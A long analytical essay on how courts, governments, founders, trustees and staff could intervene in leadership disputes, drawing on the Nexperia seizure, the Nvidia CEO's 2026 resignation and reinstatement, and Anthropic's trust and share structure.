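According to *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Dutch judiciary's summary of a later ruling, Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares. The one share it kept lets it attend shareholder meetings and receive information. Any party can ask the Chamber to lift or change the measures if circumstances change. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on 26 November 2025, arguing among other things that the Dutch state's role had made the decisions unfair. No ruling on that appeal is known.

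The court and the ministry acted under separate laws, but their interventions were connected. The state joined the court case to explain its order and the public interests involved. According to Hennis, the judges based their first ruling partly on the threat that the American restrictions and the minister's order posed to Nexperia's survival. The order therefore helped create the emergency that led the court to act without a hearing. In February 2026 the court said the minister's order had played no role in its new ruling.

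### China's response

On 4 October China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. This quickly hurt carmakers because Nexperia's European factories produce silicon wafers, but plants in Asia cut them into individual chips, package them and test them. Customers had to wait for export licences, and some production lines stopped. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that Honda cut output at a plant in Canada and Nissan scaled back production at two factories.

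On 1 November, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China announced an arrangement for resuming exports. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he described China's steps to restore supplies as "a show of goodwill". He also told parliament that Nexperia no longer showed signs of the conduct that had worried him and that the court's measures gave him confidence. Nexperia must still tell him when it moves production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

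The company remained divided after the suspension. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory, which said this disrupted its production. Headquarters replied that the Chinese managers had ignored its instructions. Nexperia also accused its Chinese units of opening unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating company seals, the stamps that Chinese firms use to authorise documents. The Chinese manufacturing business now operates independently of the European one, according to Techzine's *Nexperia denies that it intends to harm Wingtech shareholders*.

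Wingtech also suffered, reporting a net loss of more than €1 billion for 2025. Its auditor refused to approve the accounts because it could not examine Nexperia's business outside China. Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 93% lower than a year earlier, largely because it could no longer count Nexperia's sales as its own.

### Rival orders from Amsterdam and Dongguan

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan, in southern China. It asked for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control. Techzine's *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion* reported that the suit relied on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets companies challenge foreign measures they consider discriminatory. The two courts' main orders in 2026, as described by the Dutch judiciary, Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*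 (2026) and EFE's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026), were:

| Date | Court | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Amsterdam | Investigate Nexperia's management and keep the October measures in place |
| August | Dongguan | Freeze about 2.1 billion yuan ($315 million) in assets, along with stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries |
| 2 November | Dongguan | Stop several Nexperia managers and companies from transferring shares, assets or intellectual property, with fines of 100,000 yuan ($15,000) a day |
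| 11 November | Amsterdam | Make Wingtech stop obstructing Nexperia, withdraw certain claims in China and refrain from enforcing the Chinese order of 2 November, with penalties of up to €300 million |

Wingtech says it will appeal the latest Dutch ruling. It argues that the ruling violates shareholders' rights and has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Nexperia, which has sites in both countries, now faces conflicting court orders.

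The dispute now extends to who will own Nexperia. The court-appointed director and the custodian are looking for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake. According to ANP's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen*, they say the Chamber considers this within their powers. Under their "two circles" plan, Wingtech would keep the Chinese operations and outside investors would take a majority of the rest. Wingtech rejected the plan in early November and called it expropriation. Nexperia is also claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese companies for allegedly breaking internal agreements and building a competing supply chain.

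### Court or ministry?

The government and the court were both fast enough to affect a leadership dispute. The minister acted within a day of learning that the American restrictions would apply, and the judges took a few hours. The court then heard both sides and gave its reasons within a week, only slightly longer than OpenAI's investors and staff needed to reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023.

The court was more neutral than the government. It wasn't responsible for keeping factories in the Netherlands, and it judged Zhang partly on conduct that would be a problem under any owner. It would have applied the same legal test to a Dutch chief executive who ordered €200 million of unusable goods from another company he owned. Karremans had to consider European industry, Washington's demands and talks with Beijing. In those talks, he treated his order as something he could suspend to encourage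 further progress, which a judge could not properly do with a director's suspension.

Wingtech disputes the court's neutrality, saying that the Dutch authorities interfered politically in a private company and that the court-appointed administrators discriminate against Chinese investors. The state's part in the case gives Wingtech some grounds for concern, and the court made its first ruling without hearing the people who lost their powers. But an emergency hearing a few days later answered much of that second objection. The petition also came from Nexperia's own directors, and its works council, which represents staff, joined the proceedings.

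The minister's order was easier to reverse than the court's measures. It was limited to one year, and he suspended it after 50 days. The court's measures have no end date and were still in force more than 13 months after they took effect. The court said the length of the investigation was hard to predict and that more than six months would not be unusual. No report from the investigators is known as of mid-November 2026.

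A long suspension is hard to undo, even if it is legally temporary. Nexperia's European managers have run the company without its owner for over a year, the Chinese business now operates separately, and investors may soon own part of the rest. If the investigators eventually clear Zhang, the court could let him return, but the company would be very different from the one he left. Wingtech's claim of expropriation was weak when the court had only moved the votes to a custodian. It would be much stronger if a majority of the European business were sold without Wingtech's consent before the court had decided whether there was mismanagement.

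Nobody can cleanly separate the harm caused by the minister's order from the harm caused by the court's measures. China restricted exports four days after the order and three days after the court's first measures, and Beijing later complained about the court ruling too. Wingtech blames the Dutch state and is preparing an arbitration claim for more than $8 billion. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reported that Hennis told a Dutch newspaper the full claim was unlikely to succeed, partly because the state could argue that the court's measures caused the losses.

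The Dutch defense of the intervention is that doing nothing would have caused more harm. Karremans says that without it, Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared, leaving Europe dependent on others for basic chips. Outsiders cannot check this because he has not published the evidence about the planned closures, but the court's account of Zhang's orders and dismissals makes the danger plausible.

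The minister's order may not have been needed once the court had acted. A member of the Volt party accepted that the state had to act, but told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the minister had done so messily. The court removed Zhang within a day, and its measures alone have since kept him out. The minister could not have known on 30 September what the judges would do the next day, but an order lasting only until they ruled would have addressed that uncertainty with less risk of a diplomatic conflict.

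### What would carry over to an AI developer

The most useful feature of the Nexperia case is the order of the court's steps. It suspended the accused chief executive, appointed a neutral director, and then ordered an independent investigation. At OpenAI, Altman returned before lawyers examined the complaints, and the new board hired those lawyers. A court could follow the Dutch order at any company, including an AI developer. It would need to set a time limit for the investigation, since AI developers can change a great deal in a year. It should also publish the findings, which at Nexperia will be confidential unless the court decides otherwise.

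Nexperia also shows how a company's promises to a state can affect a later leadership dispute. The judges counted the company's failure to set up the promised supervisory board against Zhang, although the promise had nothing to do with who should be chief executive. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware could have a similar effect. If a chief executive blocked the work of the Safety and Security Committee, for example, directors who wanted to remove him could use the breach as evidence.

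A conflict of interest would be a natural ground for intervening at an AI company too. Altman has owned stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. The allegation against Zhang goes much further, because the judges thought he had made Nexperia buy products it could not use.

Other parts of the case depend on Dutch law. Zhang's colleagues could go to a specialist court that can suspend directors and transfer votes before finding any wrongdoing. American courts can appoint outsiders to supervise a company, but under different and usually narrower rules. The Goods Availability Act is even less suited to AI. The Dutch civil code's definition of goods includes property rights, so it might cover a developer's patents or software, but the minister would still have to connect the dispute to shortages in an emergency. Taylor Wessing (2025) expected the Netherlands to extend its investment screening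 law to some AI technologies. That would let the state examine a change of control before it happened but would not settle a dispute among directors.

The court could take control from Wingtech by moving one owner's shares to a custodian. But at OpenAI, a custodian who held the Foundation's special shares could appoint every director of the operating company. That would suspend the charity's control, which most people would want a court to protect. A judge in an OpenAI case would do better to leave those shares alone and appoint a temporary director with no vote on strategy.

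The Dutch state at least acted through written orders that Wingtech could challenge, unlike the White House when it pressed Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive in November 2026. But the Dutch authorities' formal powers did not give them control of the whole business, because the custodian could vote Wingtech's shares but could not make the Chinese factory obey headquarters. A court that took over an AI developer's board would have the same problem with engineers, who could resign, and with the cloud companies that own the computers.

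## Nvidia in November 2026: the White House presses for a chief executive's return

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and it invests in many of the companies that buy them. When Jensen Huang resigned, Emarketer analyst Asa Hiken said the AI industry's "heavy dependence" on these chips spread the uncertainty well beyond Nvidia, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Nvidia is chiefly a supplier, but whoever runs it affects almost every AI developer. Its leadership dispute is also a recent case of a government openly pressing a company in the AI industry to choose a particular leader.

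Nvidia has ordinary corporate governance, and no charity or trust controls it. The board's power to choose the chief executive was at stake in November 2026.

### Eleven days

On 8 November Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had led it ever since, apologised for being unfaithful to his wife. One relationship was with a Chinese businesswoman who had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. US officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. The Justice Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China, which the company denies. Neither allegation has been proven. Huang also acknowledged an affair with a senior Nvidia executive.

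The board announced an independent investigation the same day and soon hired outside lawyers. According to Mint's *End of the road for Jensen Huang?*, the lawyers would probably need four to six weeks. Well before then, on 11 November, the board accepted Huang's resignation as chief executive, president and director. It announced the resignation the next day without giving a reason. Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the company's first chair.

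President Donald Trump, a friend of Huang's, said on 16 November that he "would certainly not mind" if the board reinstated Huang. On 17 November Huang wrote that he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. Hours later Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang and had hired a search firm. Jones also explained the resignation for the first time, citing personal behaviour "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct standards", according to PTI's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan*.

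The White House then pressed harder. Vice President JD Vance made Trump's case to the board over the following weekend because officials thought his Silicon Valley background would help overcome the directors' reservations, a person familiar with the matter said in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Huang told House members that Vance had phoned the board to urge his return, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). But in his public Senate testimony, Huang said that Vance had called him and offered the directors access to officials who could reassure them. That testimony does not establish whether Vance spoke to any director himself, as IBTimes UK's *'Vance Called Me'* pointed out.

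On Sunday 22 November Trump wrote on social media that he hoped the board would rehire Huang. The directors voted to do so that day, and on 23 November Nvidia announced that the vote had been unanimous.

Trump told CNBC that the board had "decided to do what we wanted them to do". He did not think the board would have acted without him, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (2026). Huang denies that the president pressured the board. Neither account is reliable by itself, because Trump likes to take credit and Huang would rather owe his job to his directors.

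The timing helps a little to explain why the directors gave way. When they refused on 17 November, they already knew that Huang was willing, that many employees wanted him back and that the president favoured his return. By 22 November, the stock market had just had one of its worst weeks since 2008, Vance had stepped in, and the government had told the board that Huang was not a security risk. Trump himself said that the directors were easy to convince once the shares started falling. The White House probably affected the outcome, but nobody outside the boardroom can say whether the directors would have given way to the market alone.

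### An assurance and a recommendation

Nvidia announced that its board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government". On that basis, the directors were confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The company did not name the officials.

The directors had good reason to ask, because intelligence agencies may know things about a foreign operation against a chief executive that a board and its lawyers cannot find out. If officials keep silent, the directors have to guess, and they may dismiss an innocent person or keep a compromised one. An honest answer helps a board decide well, whatever it decides, so giving one can be a way for outsiders to protect the company's governance.

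Urging the board to appoint Huang was different, because directors don't need the government's help to judge whether someone runs a chip company well. The White House also fails the test of whether an outsider would accept a properly made decision it opposed. When Jones announced such a decision on 17 November, the White House responded by sending the vice president.

Trump treated the two acts as one. According to Mint, he told CNBC that the directors had wanted to know whether there was a security problem and that "after a lot of research" the government had told them there was not.

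The government could have given the assurance without the recommendation. The chair of Nvidia's board could have sent the Justice Department the names of Huang, Kress and an outside candidate, and asked whether the government knew of a security concern about any of them. Career officials could have answered the same question about each person, described what they had checked, and said that the choice belonged to the board. Security clearances already work in a similar way. Agencies decide who may see classified material, but the employer decides whom to hire. A clean answer would still have helped Huang by removing the most serious objection to him, but it would not have been an endorsement as long as the officials had been free to report a concern.

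In November that freedom was doubtful, because the president had already said which answer he would welcome. According to Huang, Vance offered access to officials who could provide assurances. A neutral offer would have given the directors access to officials who could tell them what the government knew, good or bad.

The public versions of the assurance also cover less than the board needed. Trump wrote that the government had "no reason to believe" Huang's return posed a security risk, and that the attorney general, Todd Blanche, had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Blanche had not made a formal statement, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). Earlier that month Blanche had said his department had not concluded whether the businesswoman was a spy. On 25 November Vance said officials had told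 him that Huang was not under investigation.

The statements about evidence of crime and about investigations concern whether Huang broke the law. But an executive can be innocent and still have had secrets stolen from him. Huang told House members that he had left his phone and other devices in a room with the businesswoman, and that he had no reason to think anyone had tampered with them. A board needs the government's help with questions like whether he was right.

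It is unclear how the government reached its answer. In Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had testified that federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia about his situation. But intelligence officials might have relied on information that required no interviews. Senator Mark Warner objected that officials normally finish an investigation and weigh the evidence before giving such assurances, according to Al Bayan's *هوانغ يكشف دور فانس في عودته إلى قيادة «إنفيديا»*. Five Democratic senators have asked which officials spoke to the board and what they promised.

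If the work was unfinished, the government should have answered that it didn't know yet. The board could then have waited for its own lawyers, who needed perhaps another two to four weeks.

### What the government could give or withhold

No law lets a president choose Nvidia's chief executive, and nobody is known to have threatened the company. But its directors already knew that Nvidia depends on the same administration for decisions worth billions of dollars.

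Export controls are the clearest example. In 2025 the Trump administration lifted restrictions that had kept Nvidia's chips out of many countries. That August it allowed Nvidia and its competitor AMD to sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, then Nvidia's second most advanced AI chip, for a planned 25% fee. Nvidia stressed that each sale would still need a government licence, Alper reported in *Senator calls for Nvidia CEO to testify on Trump approval*.

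China was probably a small part of the pressure by November 2026. Kress said on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed H200 chips there, and the company had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion while Huang was not expected to return. The broader rules on which countries can buy advanced chips matter more, and officials can change those too.

The Justice Department has also sent Nvidia subpoenas in its investigations of chip smuggling, some within weeks of the reinstatement. A person familiar with the matter told KIOS anonymously that investigators did not view the company as a target. Still, Nvidia's directors were deciding on a chief executive while prosecutors who answer to the president were asking for its records. The administration did not drop the whole affair, however. On the day Nvidia reinstated Huang, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the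 entity list, the trade blacklist on which it had earlier placed Nexperia's owner.

Federal contracts are not known to have come up in the talks. They matter more for a developer that sells its models directly to the government, as Anthropic was doing when it fell out with the Pentagon.

A director could reasonably see a chief executive the president likes as an asset to a company that depends on so many government decisions. The more licences the president can grant or refuse at his own discretion, the more influence this reasoning gives him over who leads the company. He can have this influence without making any threat, so it is hard to prove or forbid.

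Because the White House made phone calls rather than issuing a written order like the Dutch minister's at Nexperia, there is no decision for anyone to appeal. Nvidia's directors remain legally responsible for a choice that the president describes as his, and shareholders, who are best placed to sue them, made a great deal of money from it.

### The president's shares

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Trump "apparently" still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, and that the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick evidently held some too (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Khaama Press, relying on Reuters, also reported that the president holds Nvidia shares. If he does, each $10 million of stock gained about $3.1 million on the day of the reinstatement.

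Huang testified that he had not known of the stake and did not believe that Trump expected anything in return for his help, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Even without a bargain, the conflict of interest remains. Shareholders gain from having the leader the market prefers, and Trump was vouching for that leader on a question where investors' interests and the country's could differ. Friendship is an equally plausible motive, as is concern about falling markets, which he said "probably" influenced him. Outsiders cannot separate these motives, which is why conflict-of-interest rules usually require an official to step aside whatever his motives.

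Section 208 of the federal criminal code, the main conflict-of-interest rule, bars executive officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. It does not apply to Trump, because it exempts the president and vice president. Lutnick is covered, but the only relatives whose holdings count are his spouse and minor children.

Huang told House members that the White House had asked Nvidia for a $25 million donation to the president's ballroom project, and that he considered it an "honor" to contribute. Meeks pressed him about Nvidia donating while the Commerce Department was approving its chip sales. Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House oversight committee from January, said that Trump's direct involvement "raises serious national security and corruption questions", according to Associated Press' *Fury in Congress Over Huang's Reinstatement as Lawmakers Move Forward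 With Hearings* (2026). No inquiry has found that anyone acted corruptly.

The shares and the donation make the security assurance less credible, which hurts Huang if he posed no risk. An assurance from career officials with no stake in Nvidia would have been more useful to him and the board.

### What a 31% rise shows

Nvidia's shares closed at $165.05 on 23 November, up more than 31% in a day, which added nearly $1 trillion to the company's value. They had fallen from roughly $173 before the resignation, judging by the drop that Observer reported, to about $126 on the Friday before the reinstatement. The one-day gain recovered about four-fifths of what the shares had lost while Huang was away.

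Investors clearly thought Nvidia was worth much more with Huang than with an interim chief executive and an open search. The quarterly results don't explain the fall in the shares, because Nvidia reported on 17 November that its revenue had doubled in a year. Directors owe duties to shareholders, so they should take the investors' judgment seriously.

The share price doesn't show whether the directors decided freely or on good information. If the White House had threatened to cancel every export licence unless Huang returned, the shares might have risen just as much when the board gave in. Investors may also have valued things other than Huang's skill, such as an end to the uncertainty or friendlier treatment from an administration that had got what it wanted. And if a foreign government learned Nvidia's secrets, much of the harm would fall on the public rather than on investors.

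A company that gains almost $1 trillion because one person comes back also has a governance problem, because its board will find it very hard to discipline that person. Kathleen Day, a corporate governance expert who lectures at Johns Hopkins University's business school, said that the reinstatement was "just for a short-term boost to the stock market" and compared it to "wallpapering over mold", according to WFTV. The boost was only partial, as the shares were still more than a quarter below their level of a month earlier at the time of the hearing on 3 December, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*.

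### The defence of the board

Directors should be able to change their minds when they learn something new, and Nvidia's directors said they had. They cited the government's assurance and a series of discussions with Huang that satisfied them about his candour and his ability to lead.

Huang also had wide support. By 18 November about 198,000 people had signed an open letter calling for his return, including more than 10,000 who said they worked at Nvidia. Nobody has verified that they do, and 10,000 would be a minority of Nvidia's workforce of more than 36,000, whereas almost all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman in 2023. The organisers argued that Nvidia had removed Huang "without meaningful due process" and had shown no evidence that the businesswoman was a spy, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*. The complaint was fair,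 since he left before the lawyers had reported, but the organisers wanted him back in charge during the investigation. Leaving Kress in the job until it ended would have respected due process just as well, and Nvidia was in no financial trouble.

The board kept several safeguards. The independent directors are continuing the investigation, and Huang has promised to cooperate. Jones remains chair, so Huang does not lead the body that supervises him. On 17 November, before it changed its mind, the board created a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security. Nvidia is also hiring a chief compliance officer and will require customers to use software that tracks its chips.

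The compliance officer's usefulness depends on who supervises the job. Nvidia first announced that the officer would report to a committee of the board. A week later, WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reported that the officer would report to Huang and the board. The first arrangement is better, because the officer will have to check sales that Huang wants to make.

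The directors who accepted Huang's resignation also kept their seats, so Nvidia's lawyers will report to people who have already been willing to let him go. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats as a result of his return, and their successors received the lawyers' findings.

But those directors have also said they are satisfied with Huang's candour before the lawyers have finished investigating. On 3 December he told senators that he had not volunteered information about his affairs to the board. If the investigators find something worse, the directors will have to reverse themselves a second time, against the president's publicly stated wishes and remembering how the shares moved in November.

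### Critics and the inquiries in Congress

A Mint columnist, who had welcomed Huang's removal a week earlier as a sign of accountability, wrote that corporate governance in technology was "on life support" and that Nvidia's directors had lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's. Nidhi Hegde, who runs the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, accused the president of caring more about Wall Street than national security.

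Members of both parties in Congress objected too. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, responded to the board's finding of no security risk by asking, "Based on what?" Representative Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, called the decision irresponsible because Congress had not yet heard from Huang. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said that Nvidia should have "moved on without Huang". Dingell objected to the order of events and could have accepted a later reinstatement. Like Trump, Bacon wanted a particular result, but a single House member has far less to offer a company or withhold from it than a president does.

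Huang answered questions from leaders of two House committees for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors on 1 December. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the foreign affairs committee, accused him of "willful blindness" to national security. Meeks said the White House had given Huang a memo advising him on his testimony and reminding him to be "thoughtful". So the administration was still involved in Huang's affairs after the board had made its decision. Huang also said he had regularly deleted his messages, including those with the president, and would now preserve them, so part of the record of November may be gone.

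Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified on 2 December and contradicted Huang, according to lawmakers. At a public hearing before the Senate Banking Committee the next day, Huang said Trump had phoned him twice after he resigned, and had said in the first call that he would be "delighted" to see Huang back as chief executive.

The committee voted to subpoena Lutnick if he does not appear at a public hearing on 17 December. Its chair, Tim Scott, and another Republican, Pete Ricketts, also favour subpoenas for Nvidia's directors, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to attend a classified session on 9 December. Democrats take control of Congress in January, when Warren will succeed Scott as chair. Meeks, who is in line to chair the foreign affairs committee, wants to question Nvidia's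 directors, Lutnick and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio.

The directors' testimony would be the most valuable evidence, because they know who contacted them, what the officials said about national security, and whether anyone mentioned licences or investigations. Congress can ask them about this without taking a position on who should run Nvidia. It should time its questions carefully, though, because directors who expect hostile questions about Huang may find it as hard to keep him as it was to refuse the president. Jacob Bourne, another Emarketer analyst, told CBS News that lawmakers were "raising questions about the durability of his reinstatement".

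Nvidia's board is formally as independent as it was before 8 November. The same directors can still dismiss Huang, and no official has gained the right to approve or block their choice. Whether they can still use that power in practice will be clearer when the lawyers report, which was originally expected in December.

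## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: who could defend it

Anthropic has not had a public leadership dispute, so nobody knows how well its governance would hold up in one. Before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the company redistributed its votes so that public investors would share in its profits but have almost no say in who runs it. The seven founders and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust now hold most of the power over the board.

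### Who elects the directors

Anthropic has five classes of shares, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in October. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains who holds them.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
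| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |

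The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, as Stokel-Walker explains. General votes decide the other three, so the founders choose those directors.

The founders' power does not depend on how much of the company they own. Together they hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company, according to share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes.

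Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority directs the whole Class F share. Without a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, according to Lichtenberg. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust should outlast the founders' control.

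Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Anthropic's executives picked the first five, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique. In late October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

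The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). A trustee who can move straight into a senior job at the company has a financial reason to stay on good terms with management, even without owning shares, although Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he favoured the company as a trustee. A waiting period of two or three years before trustees could work for Anthropic would remove most of this incentive.

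### What changed after 2023

Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it had designed the arrangements to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". It created the Class T shares that year, during a funding round. The trust gained its power over the board in stages. It elected one of five directors in early 2024 and was due to elect three of the five from that November.

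Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that trust-appointed directors became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They lost that majority within weeks, when Jay Kreps, another trust-appointed director, resigned in May. loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. For more than four months, the trust's appointees held only three of the six occupied seats, while the trust had the right to a board majority. Recruiting a director for a company this large may take time, but during a leadership dispute an empty seat could leave the trust without control of the board.

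The founders' extra votes are new, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The employees' votes are also new, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Under the 2023 design, the main question was whether investors could defeat the trust. Investors now matter much less, and the founders could be the trust's strongest opponents.

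### Who can change the trust's powers

Anthropic's charter before the listing gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, according to loops. They could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Delaware law adds some protection, because the board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. A class of shares also normally gets its own vote on amendments that would harm its special rights.

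The trust is also governed by a trust agreement, which was not public when loops wrote. He presumed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Fortune (2026), reporting on Fried and Reiter's argument about "mission guardians", similarly described a supermajority of Anthropic's investors as able to terminate it. If that power survived the listing and depends on general votes, investors can no longer use it without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of those votes.

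The prospectus introduced another possible route, since the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the document. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each has pledged to charity, so an employee who has pledged nothing would have little or no say. The Class E shares expire when the founders' share does, and after that the two groups could no longer overrule the trust this way.

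### A dismissal that the founders oppose

Imagine a dispute at Anthropic a few years from now. All seven founders are still there, and one of them is chief executive. The four trust-appointed directors conclude that the chief executive has been withholding safety test results from the board, and they want to appoint a new chief executive. The other three directors, chosen by the founders, disagree.

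The trust cannot dismiss a chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the board can. If every seat is filled, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three. If one of the trust's seats is empty, the vote ties at three and the motion fails. (Under the charter before the listing, the chief executive could break ties except where he had a conflict of interest, as he would here.) With a margin of one vote, any special condition on a trust seat could matter, and thezvi describes one of the four seats as "trickier" than the others.

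The founders can use their own votes to replace the three directors they chose, but this does not give them a majority. Delaware law normally lets only the class of shares that elected a director remove that director without cause. It may let shareholders as a whole remove a director for serious misconduct, and the founders hold 50.1% of all shareholder votes. They could try this unless Anthropic's charter rules it out, but Delaware courts don't treat a disagreement over who should be chief executive as misconduct.

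The founders' next step would be to lobby the trustees, who can replace the four directors at once. The founders have no vote on who the trustees are, but they know them personally and control much of the information the trustees receive about the company. The four directors should therefore explain their reasons to the trustees before voting. In 2023, OpenAI's board had no higher body to convince, and it failed to convince the company's staff.

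If the trustees stand by their directors, the founders can ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Any four of the seven founders control the Class F share, so the chief executive first needs the support of three others. If one founder has left and the rest split three against three, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders, which gives public investors real influence.

Staff could defend the Trust by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, compared with about 770 at OpenAI at the time of that threat, so a mass walkout would be harder to organise. The resignation of a few hundred senior researchers might do as much harm, though. The founders would have to be careful about joining a walkout, because if leaving the company means leaving the LLC, a mass resignation by founders would end their voting control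 after 90 days.

**Investors and cloud suppliers.** Amazon and Google have no general votes, but Anthropic depends on their computers. It has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses all the capacity, according to press figures that thezvi quotes. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would probably break its contract and lose a huge customer. It could apply pressure more safely by offering jobs to departing staff, as Microsoft did in 2023. Google and Amazon both build their own AI models, so they would have work for those staff.

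Anthropic's directors would be in a much stronger financial position than OpenAI's were. In June 2026 the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive for some time without new investment. But its shares now trade every day, so directors would see the share price react to the dismissal within minutes.

Either side could go to Delaware's Court of Chancery. Section 225 of the state's corporation law lets any shareholder or director ask the court to decide whether the removal of an officer or director was valid. Judges usually hear such cases quickly. Even a fast case usually takes weeks, but the judge can order the company to avoid major decisions in the meantime. The court would protect the company's governance by deciding whether the directors followed the rules, and it would leave the choice of chief executive to whoever had the right to make it.

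Under the formal rules, the directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the founders' 50.1% is not enough to bring him back. The employees would probably decide the outcome, because they can vote with the founders as well as threaten to leave, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 could only threaten to leave.

Employees would also be using the company's own rules if they voted to overrule the trust, so an outsider who wanted to protect Anthropic's governance would have to accept the result. Restoring the trust's decision would override those rules, even if the trust's directors were right about the chief executive. An official could still check that the founders counted the votes correctly and that nobody threatened employees to get them.

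### Who outside could enforce the arrangement

Delaware's public benefit corporation law lets shareholders sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. While Anthropic was private, suing required 2% of its stock, worth about $19 billion at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Since the listing, $2 million of stock is enough, and investors can combine their holdings to reach that amount. A charity could also sue if the founders gave it enough shares.

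The lower threshold makes it easier to sue but not to win, because the duty is as loose as before. The law also protects investors' financial interests, so a hedge fund could use it against directors who delayed a profitable model for safety reasons. The trust probably cannot sue under this law, because its single share is far below 2% and has no obvious market value. Its better remedy is to replace directors who neglect the mission, but it can do that only while its power is intact.

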